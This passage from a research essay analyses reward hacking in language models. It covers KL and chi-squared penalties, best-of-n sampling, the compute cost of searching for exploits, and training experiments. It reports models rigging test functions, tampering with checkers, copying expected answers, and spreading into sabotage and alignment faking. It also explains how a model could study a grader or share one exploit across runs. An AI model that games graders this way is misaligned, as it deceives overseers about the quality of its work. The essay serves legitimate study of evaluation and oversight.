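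GPT-3.5, used as an outside judge, also rated the silent policies worse. It chose the untrained model's transcripts over the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that the reference model shows about once in 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from Mixtral.

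They say that systems of that time were too weak to show the full failure described in the theorem. Silence is simple for reasons other than maximising reward, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that reward-maximising policies are simple. It does show that training can steer a reference model into a simple pattern with only a small KL penalty. The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little.

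The proposed remedy is to change the reference model. A "pessimistic" imitator gives each action the lowest probability it has under any sufficiently plausible hypothesis, rather than an average over hypotheses. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help. If the true description of the trusted people is among the plausible hypotheses, anything they would never do gets zero probability, and a KL penalty then rules it out. But nobody knows how to build a practical version, and it could rule out useful things that people would never think of.

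### What if the penalty grew faster?

Developers could also keep the reference model and replace the KL divergence. The leading alternative is the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = E[ π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1 ],

where the average follows the policy π. It uses the ratio of the two probabilities where KL uses the ratio's logarithm. Zhang and colleagues use the Rényi divergence, a family that includes KL as a limiting case. Its version of order 2 is log(1 + χ²).

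| How often the policy uses a one-in-a-million exploit | KL | Chi-squared | Rényi, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 13.8 | about 1,000,000 | 13.8 |
| One time in 50 | 0.18 | about 400 | 6.0 |
| One time in 1,000 | 0.006 | about 1 | 0.7 |

For a policy that always games, the Rényi divergence is no larger than KL. The two differ most when a policy games only occasionally, which is when the KL penalty is weakest.

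Chi-squared also prevents the cheap exploits in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, as long as rewards have a finite variance. If σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model, a policy can raise its average reward by at most

σ · √χ².

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the divergence is small, the gain must be small too. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar limit for Rényi divergences, which covers many heavy-tailed rewards but not the heaviest. They tested it by raising a proxy reward to powers up to 10, which keeps the ranking of outputs but makes the tail heavier. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it usually rose and then levelled off.

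With a chi-squared penalty, the best policy multiplies each output's original probability by a linear function of its reward, rather than the exponential function that applies under a KL penalty. For example, an exploit might have an original probability of one in a million and a reward of 1, while every other output has a reward of 0. At β = 0.1, the exploit would appear in only six outputs in a million under the chi-squared penalty, compared with about 2% of outputs under KL.

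The same β also suppresses honest work. If the reference model solves a problem honestly once in a thousand attempts, the best policy at β = 0.1 solves it 96% of the time under KL and 0.6% of the time under chi-squared. To reach 96% under chi-squared, a developer would have to lower β to about 0.0005. The one-in-a-million exploit would then appear in about 0.1% of outputs on the problem where it occurs, still well below 2%, but so would an equally rare honest solution on its problem.

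Like a KL penalty, a chi-squared penalty doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of an exploit and an honest solution that earn the same reward. But it does limit the exploit's advantage when the reward model prefers it. If the honest solution again has a probability of one in a thousand and β = 0.05, a reward bonus of 0.5 multiplies the exploit's odds by about 1.5, compared with about 22,000 under KL.

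Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, also argue that KL is too weak, and prove guarantees for a chi-squared method that learns from a fixed set of human preferences. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a guarantee for reinforcement learning. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation r on what the reference policy does. Measuring each gain in standard deviations of that reward, they prove that

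true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ).

With r = 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward must have improved if the proxy has risen by more than 0.6 standard deviations. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any policy will exceed that threshold, and developers have to know r to use it.

### Penalising the states a policy reaches

Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem uses the divergence between occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there. The usual penalty compares only the actions that two policies choose in the same state. In one of their environments, a policy gives insulin to a simulated diabetes patient and earns proxy reward for keeping insulin costs down. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the individual actions, but over time it moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.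 A penalty on actions therefore misses most of a change that a penalty on states would capture directly.

They tested both kinds of penalty in five environments:

- In a traffic simulator, the proxy rewards average speed and the true reward is short commutes. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps so that the highway would flow freely.
- In a pandemic simulator, the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns.
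- The glucose simulator rewards patient health, while the proxy stresses the cost of insulin.
- In a chatbot task, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the truth.
- In a small grid world, a robot should water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

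| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no further training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
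| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward, no penalty | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

In most of these environments, whether the penalty covered states or only actions mattered more than the choice of divergence. In the glucose simulator, policies trained with either action-only penalty did no better than the reference policy, while those trained with either penalty that included states did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Replacing KL with chi-squared usually improved results slightly, and by a lot in the tomato world. For the chatbot, the gain was only 0.13, less than the variation between the KL runs.

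A penalty on states has no extra benefit for a chatbot that writes a single reply, because the two kinds of penalty are equivalent there. They can differ once a model uses tools or talks with people over many turns. The penalty on states is harder to apply because nobody can calculate it exactly, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to estimate it.

These are also best-case scores, because the table reports each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a developer can't measure true reward in practice. But chi-squared and state-based penalties tended to work over a wider range of strengths, which makes choosing a bad strength less likely.

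In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider the method's worst-case guarantee weak. They train a policy against the worst true reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and report better worst-case results in all their environments.

The amount of useful improvement lost to a penalty varies widely between simulators. The chi-squared penalty on states and actions kept about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose simulators, but about 11% in the pandemic simulator. A good pandemic policy may have to differ a lot from the reference policy, and the penalty discourages large differences even when they are improvements.

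Hsu and colleagues found a similar loss in best-of-n sampling, using small models on maths and multiple-choice questions. As they increased the number of samples from 1 to 1,024, picking the highest-scoring answer typically improved accuracy at first and then reduced it. A selection rule based on chi-squared avoided the decline, but its accuracy stopped improving early, even where the reward model was reliable enough for more samples to help. Their own method uses an estimate of each prompt's reward tail to choose between the two rules, and it reached higher peak accuracy than the chi-squared rule. The estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 samples, so the method needs many answers to each question to choose reliably.

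## Do limits on compute make gaming expensive?

A KL penalty stops applying once training ends, but running the finished model still costs money. A model that searches for an exploit during a test uses compute on every attempt, and has to use more to search for the next one. The simplest way to search is best-of-n sampling, in which a program keeps whichever of n outputs has the highest proxy reward. If that output is an exploit, the program keeps it even if nobody intended any gaming.

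### How far can sampling move a policy?

Keeping the best of n outputs amounts to using a new policy, one that gives high-scoring outputs more often. Its KL divergence from the original policy is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n.

The bound is 5.9 nats for a thousand samples and 12.8 for a million. When the number of samples n is large, the bound is close to log n − 1, so each extra nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples. Reaching 20 nats would take at least 1.3 billion samples.

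Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers used to treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Their example is a model that gives two outputs equally often, only one of which earns a reward. Drawing more samples can at most make it give the rewarded output every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as the number of samples increases.

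A cap on the number of samples limits rare exploits much more than a cap on KL divergence does. An exploit can't be more than n times as likely to appear among n samples as in a single one. With 100 samples, a one-in-a-million exploit is therefore chosen at most once in 10,000 tries. The KL bound for 100 samples is 3.6 nats, and another policy within that bound could produce the same exploit about 30% of the time. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the KL bound to stricter measures, including the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is at most log(n²/(2n − 1)). So best-of-n can't gain an enormous reward at almost no KL divergence, as some policies can.

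Sampling can still do harm well before it reaches very rare outputs. Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n against their proxy reward models as well as reinforcement learning, and found that the gold score followed

gold score = d(a − b·d),

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. They chose this form using data from up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with up to 60,000. On such a curve, quality peaks at a quarter of the divergence at which the whole gain has disappeared. If the gain disappeared at 10 nats, which is about 60,000 samples, the peak would come at 2.5 nats, or only 32 samples. Nearly all the compute would go into making the answers worse.

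Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation. The same KL divergence can therefore correspond to very different amounts of gaming, depending on the method.

### The price of a blind search

Suppose a model searches for an exploit by blind trial and error. If each attempt finds it with probability p, the chance that n attempts all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to one half when n is about 0.693/p. If p is one in a million, that is about 693,000 attempts.

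Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a million output tokens in November 2026 at $40 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's most capable generally available model, and $0.50 for the small Claude Haiku 5.5. In its worked example, an hour-long coding session with Claude Opus 5.5 costs $0.58. The table uses these prices to show the cost of a 50% chance of finding the exploit. The figures for short answers are based on 1,000 tokens per answer and exclude the cost of the prompt and the grader.

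| How often an attempt hits the exploit | Attempts needed | Short answers, Haiku 5.5 | Short answers, Fable 5.2 | Coding sessions, Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in a thousand | 693 | $0.35 | $28 | $400 |
| Once in a million | 693,000 | $350 | $28,000 | $400,000 |
| Once in a billion | 693 million | $350,000 | $28 million | $400 million |

Anthropic halves its token prices for customers who can wait for their results, so the short-answer searches could cost half as much.

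Limits on compute look like a much better deterrent to gaming than a KL penalty. The number of attempts a blind search needs is proportional to the exploit's rarity, while the KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of that rarity. Finding a one-in-a-trillion exploit therefore takes a million times as many attempts as finding a one-in-a-million exploit.

However, a model taking a test doesn't normally pay for its tokens, so the price alone may not deter gaming. The evaluator can instead cap the number of tokens or attempts. Such a cap is less like a price than like the limited reach that Ahmadi and colleagues studied, where people can move freely up to a limit. A blind search also needs something to score each attempt. If the model can submit only once and has no copy of the grader, it has no basis for choosing which of its 693,000 answers to submit.

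### Searching with some idea of what to look for

The figures in the table are for a model that learns nothing about the grader from the prompt, the files it can open or its own failed attempts. A capable model can do better, for example by reading a test script, noticing that it checks only three inputs, and writing a program that handles those three. If 20,000 tokens of reasoning gave Fable 5.2 an even chance of finding the exploit, the search would cost 80 cents instead of $28,000.

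The 80 cents is a made-up figure, and as far as I know it doesn't need to be typical. It is still clear enough that the relevant probability is the chance of the exploit after the model has thought about the grader, not before.

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, investigated a July incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. It found that many of the agents had put effort into learning how the test scored them.

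A model also needs to find an exploit only once. If it can save a note for later runs, or pass one to other copies of itself, the next use takes no more compute than an ordinary answer. Spread over 100,000 tasks, the $28,000 search comes to 28 cents a task. Capping compute for each run separately doesn't prevent this, because many runs can share one search.

Progress in AI further reduces the compute that gaming requires. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to a fiftyfold reduction, and it covers the compute used to train a model rather than to run one.

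In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured running costs, which are closer to the cost of a search. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute about a factor of three to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses their figure of 3.2 for science questions, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. If prices kept falling five- to tenfold a year, the $28,000 search would cost $280 to $1,100 two years later. Falling prices would not affect a cap set in tokens, but a better model may need fewer tokens.

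Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of three to 18 a year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. This doesn't help the evaluator much, because if honest work on difficult tasks takes more compute, the cap has to rise too, and the model can use the extra compute for gaming. Gundlach and colleagues mention that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. At Haiku 5.5's price, $3,000 buys six million short answers, enough for a more than 99% chance of finding an exploit that appears in one answer in a million.

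### The plan to charge for email

Computer scientists have tried to deter spam, a different kind of gaming, by making it use more compute. Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that anyone sending an email should first have to solve a small puzzle. If each puzzle took ten seconds of computing, somebody writing to a friend would hardly notice, but emailing a million strangers would take almost four months of computing.

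They required the puzzle to be moderately hard to solve and easy to check. One example is finding a square root modulo a large prime, which the recipient can check with a single multiplication. They also required that solving many puzzles together take about as much computation per puzzle as solving one. Each puzzle therefore depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so a sender can't reuse a solution. An exploit that works on many tasks fails the requirement on computation per puzzle, because a system can reuse it.

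Dwork and Naor weren't very worried about someone finding a shortcut to solving the puzzle. A cheat who sent few messages would do little harm, and one who sent many would attract suspicion, after which the authorities could change the puzzle. The same reasoning may apply to a grader, provided that somebody notices the exploit.

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They put a spammer's costs at about $2 a day for each computer, including wages. Spammers had at times charged 0.1 cents per email, and at that price 2,000 emails a day would cover the costs. To make spam unprofitable, each puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds. That would limit a computer to about 2,000 emails a day, 33 times the 60 or so legitimate emails the average computer sent, not counting mailing lists. But spammers would buy fast machines,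 and even with puzzles designed to run at similar speeds on different computers, the fastest were about four times as fast as the slowest. A puzzle hard enough to hold the fastest machines to 2,000 emails a day would limit the slowest to about 500, or about eight times the average.

Spammers could also steal computing power. If they controlled a million infected machines, keeping spam to 1% of legitimate email would require limiting each machine to 250 emails a day, only about four times the legitimate average. Laurie and Clayton checked records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The two limits would have stopped 0.6% and 1.6% of them from sending their usual email. Because many people send email in bursts, applying the limits hourly would have raised those figures to 5% and 13%.

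These percentages would have applied to every email user in the world, and some spam would still have been sent. Laurie and Clayton wanted a gap of "many orders of magnitude" between what honest senders and spammers could do, but found a factor of four or eight.

The margin for AI models can be far larger or far smaller. When an honest solution takes one coding session and the only exploit is a one-in-a-million accident, blind search takes hundreds of thousands of times as much compute as honest work, so a cap can easily block the search and allow the work. But a model needs perhaps 200 tokens to mark a difficult test as "skip". Those tokens cost less than half a cent from Opus 5.5, while the honest session costs 58 cents, so any cap low enough to prevent the gaming would also prevent the honest work.

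The same difficulty arises with hard problems even when the search is blind. If honest solutions are a thousand times rarer than exploits, finding an honest solution takes about a thousand times the budget needed to find an exploit. If the grader gives both the same top score, changing n affects the share of exploits among the successes no more than changing the KL penalty did.

### Charging some senders more than others

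The first version of Laurie and Clayton's paper, from May 2004, concluded that proof-of-work would not solve the spam problem. Laurie then accepted in a mailing-list reply (*Proof-of-work analysis*, 2004) that requiring proof-of-work only for a first contact between strangers might change the calculation, though it would add complications. Dwork and Naor had already suggested exempting regular correspondents. The corrected version of Laurie and Clayton's paper, from September, rejects only the simple scheme in which every email carries a puzzle.

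Later proposals developed this idea. Debin Liu and Jean Camp answered in 2006 with *Proof of Work can Work*, which proposed requiring different amounts of work from senders according to their reputations. *Proof of Work (Cannot, Can, Does Currently) Work* traces the original objection to the very different costs that honest and malicious senders face. In *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, Gardner-Stephen proposed using an ordinary spam filter to decide which senders must solve a puzzle.

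All these schemes create the cost difference that Spence's theory requires, but they need another way to tell honest senders from spammers. An evaluator could likewise give a smaller compute budget to a model whose work looks suspicious. That would make gaming more expensive only if the evaluator could already detect some of it, and an exploit that looked like honest work would get the full budget.

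## Is it costly for a model to learn to game in training?

Capping compute during a test doesn't stop a model from using an exploit it already knows. Models can learn exploits earlier, during reinforcement learning, when developers pay for a huge number of attempts and a grader scores each one. But a rare exploit can go undiscovered for an entire training run, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the model samples.

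### The wait for a first example

Suppose each rollout has probability p of using a certain exploit. The chance that the exploit appears at least once in N rollouts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ,

which is close to pN as long as pN is small. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected about 19 million rollouts from 325 training runs. The table gives the chance for that many rollouts, and for a smaller and a larger number.

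| How often a rollout uses the exploit | 100,000 rollouts | 19 million rollouts | 1 billion rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in a million | about 10% | almost certain | almost certain |
| Once in a billion | 0.01% | about 2% | 63% |
| Once in a trillion | 0.00001% | 0.002% | 0.1% |

An average run in that dataset had about 59,000 rollouts, so an exploit that occurs once in a million rollouts would have had about a 6% chance of appearing in it. But the probabilities of different exploits add up. If a task has a thousand possible exploits and the model uses each one once in a billion rollouts, some exploit will appear about once in a million rollouts.

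GRPO scores each attempt relative to others at the same prompt, so it leaves the policy unchanged when every attempt in the group earns the same reward. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that a model with two possible responses, one rewarded and one unrewarded, needs on average at least 1/(b·p₀) groups before it can improve, where b is the number of attempts per group and p₀ is the starting probability of the rewarded response. For a one-in-a-million response and groups of 16, that minimum is 62,500 groups. At 16 groups per training step, the usual number in Deng and colleagues' runs, this would take about 3,900 steps, while their runs averaged 232.

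Experiments have found that a model learns nothing until it earns its first reward. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), models that never produced a target quotation before training failed to learn it when only that quotation earned a reward. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tried four training methods on a task that the starting model never solved. None earned a reward, although two ran for about five times as long as the others. All four succeeded on an easier version that the starting model already solved about 20% of the time.

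A language model almost never gives an output a probability of exactly zero, because the usual way of computing probabilities leaves every possible text with some chance (*The Invisible Leash*, 2025). Even a rare exploit therefore remains possible. Its probability can also rise or fall before the model ever produces it, because rewards for other outputs change the same network. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), which reviews a dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything they couldn't already do, cites work in which rare successes on hard prompts disappeared because small groups of samples kept missing them. The same could happen to a rare exploit.

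### After the first reward

GRPO scores each attempt at a task by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an exploit is the only attempt out of 16 to earn a reward. It scores √15, or about 3.9, and each failure scores about −0.26. If half the group earns the reward, each success scores only 1. If the other 15 attempts solve the task honestly, all 16 earn the same reward and the exploit gets no reinforcement. So training reinforces an exploit most on tasks that the model can't yet do.

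As training makes the exploit more likely, more groups contain it, so training rewards it more often. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measures how long this takes from different starting points. Prime Intellect, which sells computing power for AI training, asked a 1-billion-parameter model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using one particular word.

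| Secretly rewarded word | Share of stories with it before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" was in 48% of stories when the run stopped at step 100. The experiment can't establish Prime Intellect's conclusion that no exploit is too rare for training to find. With 128 attempts per step, "Tuesday" would have appeared about once every five steps from the start. A one-in-a-million word would have had about a 1% chance of appearing in the whole run.

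In a second set of experiments, the model also had to follow visible instructions about its writing. When it earned credit only for meeting every instruction, which it almost never did, the secret word appeared in half of its answers by step 38. When it earned partial credit for each of seven instructions, and so could improve gradually, this took until step 77. These seem to be single runs, but the difference is what we would expect from GRPO's scoring.

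### A cost that training pays once

In strategic classification, an agent incurs the manipulation cost every time it alters something. For example, each time a spammer removes the phone number from a message, he loses the customers that message would have brought. By contrast, a model may need a great many rollouts to find an exploit in training, but afterwards the behaviour is in its weights, and using it again only requires writing the output.

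Suppose that discovering an exploit costs D, each use costs c and each use gains g. Over n uses, gaming pays if

n·g > D + n·c.

Hardt and colleagues' game includes only c, the cost of gaming each time. If c is larger than the gain g, gaming is never worthwhile, however often the agent does it. If c is close to zero, gaming is worthwhile for any one-time cost D once the number of uses n is large enough. One run of the larger model in Deng and colleagues' experiment took about 49 GPU-hours. If an exploit from that run were useful on a million later tasks, the run would average less than 0.2 GPU-seconds per task.

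Even this comparison overstates how much D deters gaming, because nobody weighs D against g. The developers pay for the rollouts to teach the model to code, and would pay for them whether or not an exploit turned up. The training algorithm doesn't subtract their cost from the reward, and that cost gives the finished model no reason to avoid the exploit. The difficulty of discovering an exploit only determines whether and when one turns up during a run.

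The best evidence that learning to game is slow only the first time comes from Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems with a flawed test program that had three loopholes. One let the model return an object that compares as equal to anything. Hacking reached a sustained rate of 25% after about 164 steps. At about step 180, with the rate at 40%, they switched a copy of the model to an accurate test program. The rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and was 3% after 80. When they brought back the flawed program, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps.

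The sevenfold difference in speed arose partly because the model still hacked about once in 33 attempts when the loopholes reopened, so it didn't have to rediscover hacking before training could reinforce it. This is consistent with the model having kept what it learned. It could also still explain why the flawed tests would accept a bad solution, about as well as before the accurate testing began. The switching experiments used only one model, so the size of the difference may not be typical.

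### What changes the date of discovery?

In their SimHack experiments, Deng and colleagues ran the largest test so far of what speeds up or delays hacking in training. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on nearly a thousand medium and hard programming problems, using 33 training recipes. Each recipe combined a starting model, an order of problems, a number of rollouts per prompt and settings such as the learning rate. The 325 runs took about 9,000 GPU-hours.

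Each run had one of two planted loopholes. In 305 runs, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but did not show the function. A model could write its own run_tests() and earn the full reward if its code passed that version. In the other 20 runs, the grader accepted any program that gave the right output for the examples in the prompt, so a model could memorise those examples.

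Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. For the run_tests() loophole, they also count a correct solution as a hack if it comes with a rigged test, so a model can reach onset while some of its high scores still come from correct solutions.

Models that hacked more before training often did not reach onset sooner, and some took much longer than models that had hacked less. Models with the same starting point reached onset at very different times under different recipes, and repeated runs of a single recipe also varied. In the runs with visible examples, blatant memorisation was at first much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples, but memorisation later took over.

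Gaming began at an earlier training step when there were more rollouts per prompt, which would make sense if onset depends on a first example turning up. But a step with 64 rollouts per prompt contains four times as many attempts as a step with 16, so an earlier step doesn't necessarily mean fewer attempts. Gaming also began earlier when training started with easy problems than with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few honest successes compete with the exploit.

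SimHack is a small simulator that learns from completed runs how a reward on one problem changes behaviour on the others. After being fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted onset for the larger model under eight recipes. Its median prediction was off by 11% on average. Using five runs of a recipe to predict the outcome of five more gave an average error of 24%. For the recipe with the lowest learning rate, both errors were exactly zero, probably because most of those runs never reached onset and so were counted as reaching it at their final step. Without that recipe, the errors are about 13% and 27%.

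The researchers then used the simulator to choose four promising orders for the problems and tested them in real training, without changing the reward or the loophole. On average, the model trained 96.6% longer before hacking dominated than it did under four ordinary orders. Its honest accuracy before that point was also about 5% higher in relative terms. The comparison somewhat favors the chosen orders, because the ordinary ones included the easy-first order and one that put the most hackable problems first.

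Small models and planted loopholes suit this kind of question because the researchers know exactly what to count as a hack and can repeat each run ten times, which would be very expensive with a leading model. I trust the results about what hastens or delays an exploit more than the number of steps it took. A more capable model may think of the exploit sooner, but it also solves more problems honestly, so it has less to gain from the exploit. Loopholes in real training environments also differ from task to task, whereas here a single trick worked on every problem in a run.

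Some attempts to produce hacking have failed. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 750 problems with 26 kinds of loophole. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. Having more kinds of exploit may have made each one slower to spread, though the group suspects that Qwen3 models do not readily carry hacking over from one problem to another.

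### Learning an exploit from somebody else

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a model can learn gaming from another model, without having to discover an exploit itself. In the task, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It receives one file with the puzzle and another with the program that checks the answer, and it can edit both. It can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target to something easier, or making the checker accept everything. The researchers keep the original puzzle, so they always know whether the model solved it.

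With reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to hack, and the other six got better at the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned those six on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the checker, as developers often do, and about 1.2% (fewer than 200) were hacks. The fine-tuned models still almost never hacked. But when reinforcement learning resumed, two of them reached hacking rates of 80% to 90%, and one of these, Qwen2.5-7B, hacked 96% of the time in the final evaluation. Others stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly hacked at all.

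The examples also influenced which exploit the model used. Qwen2.5-7B tampered with the checker, as o4-mini had sometimes done. A 3-billion-parameter model that learned to hack without examples changed the puzzle's target instead.

Khalifa and colleagues next tested three of the models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, showing them some of the tests and hiding the rest. They measured what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks, such as programs with the expected answers written into them. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this share rose from 4% before any training to 41% after it. For Qwen2.5-7B it rose from 3% to 38%, and for Qwen3-8B it was 17% after training. A language model classified the solutions and agreed with human judges moderately to well, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, the models had apparently learned something more general than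 one exploit, because training had taught them to edit a puzzle's files and on HumanEval they copied answers from the tests instead.

Fine-tuning on another model's hacked solutions makes exploits easier to discover. Qwen2.5-7B used an exploit that o4-mini had found, and what it learned carried over to tasks with a different loophole. If developers then use the fine-tuned model as the reference model, the KL penalty also discourages the exploit less, because the exploit is no longer so unusual for that model. Removing the hacked solutions before fine-tuning kept hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other remedy the researchers tried. This required knowing which solutions were hacks, which is easy for arithmetic and much harder for most other work.

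### When hacking spreads beyond coding

For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught Claude models about several hacks, either in the prompt or through invented documents, and then trained them on coding environments from Anthropic's own production training. The models learned to hack, and they also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests, by cooperating with malicious users, sabotaging safety research and pretending to be aligned. Telling the models during training that hacking was acceptable largely prevented this wider misbehaviour, even though they still hacked.

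Attempts to repeat this with open models have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, report a reproduction at the UK AI Security Institute with four models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. Most runs in which the prompt described the hacks led to hacking, but broad misalignment was uneven. Among these prompted runs, those listed as the worst averaged 4% to 6% misaligned answers. One model that had learned about the hacks from documents averaged 13%. It framed a human colleague for wrongdoing in 65% of trials on one test, but gave misaligned answers at most 6% of the time on the others.

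Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a more consistent effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which it could pass only by hacking, and included hints in the prompt about how to do so. Misalignment rose as hacking became common, but not in runs where the model never learned to hack. As in Anthropic's experiment, telling the model that hacking was acceptable prevented the rise. So learning to hack can make a model's other behaviour worse, though how much seems to depend on the model and on how it interprets the hacking.

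Because the researchers described the hacks to the models first, these experiments show more about how much such descriptions help than about how hard exploits are to discover. In Golechha and colleagues' experiment, both GPT-OSS models failed to learn hacking when given only documents about it, but learned it when the prompt also described the hacks. Jose and Stastny gave their model about 56,000 documents on reward hacking before training, and nearly every run was hacking within 10 to 15 steps, faster and more reliably than in runs without the documents. The documents also presented hacking favourably, which may have contributed. Future models' ordinary training data will probably contain a good deal about reward hacking, including the papers that describe these exploits.

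### How much time does the difficulty buy?

Someone could reply that the effort of finding an exploit is still a useful barrier, even if the model only has to find it once. If discovery takes long enough, developers can find the loophole first and close it, so the exploit never earns enough reward to make up for the effort of finding it.

This works if the exploit is so rare that it is unlikely to appear in the whole run. EleutherAI notes in a study of early warning signs that a hacking rate far below one per run would make the run fairly safe but is hard to measure. If n trial attempts contain no exploit, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n per attempt. To show that a run of 60,000 rollouts should contain less than one exploit on average, a developer would need about 180,000 attempts without an exploit, three times as many as in the run. The developer would also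 need a reliable way to recognise exploits that nobody has thought of yet.

It can also work if developers notice the exploit while it is still uncommon. In Beigi and colleagues' main run, the model could explain how to exploit the tests about 60 steps before hacking became sustained. At checkpoints where the model understood the loopholes well but hacked less than 5% of the time, the hacking rate 20 steps later was 37%. Questioning the model can therefore give some warning, but reading its reasoning may not be enough, because the first exploits can be accidental. EleutherAI fine-tuned a model on examples of hacking and searched its reasoning for words such as "cheat" or "bypass". At an early checkpoint, the reasoning contained no such words in 62.5% of successful exploits, compared with 17% later on.

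Closing a loophole is less effective once the model has learned to use it. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of their three loopholes at step 180, the model switched to the third, and 60 steps later it was using it in 49% to 61% of its attempts. Fixing the grader and restarting from a checkpoint saved before training had rewarded hacking would be safer, but developers would lose the legitimate progress made since. They would also have to keep the hacked solutions out of the data for later models. Developers could also penalise the hacks they detect, but this can teach a model to hide its hacking.

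The delay is therefore most useful when loopholes are few and developers can fix them faster than new ones turn up in training. These conditions may no longer hold for the largest training runs. Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 report in which Anthropic said that reward hacks and loopholes had begun to appear faster than it could filter or fix them.

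## Do capable models game whenever it is cheap?

In Hardt and colleagues' game, a model that cares only about its score and can change its output freely does best by using any exploit that would score higher than its honest work. On a test with easy loopholes, such a model would game whenever it found one and doubted its own answer. The game therefore gives developers who can't close every loophole in time no reason to expect models to leave some alone.

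Most of the models researchers tested in 2026 gamed much less than that. The reason for their restraint matters because some kinds would disappear as models improve, while others might not.

### How often models use a loophole

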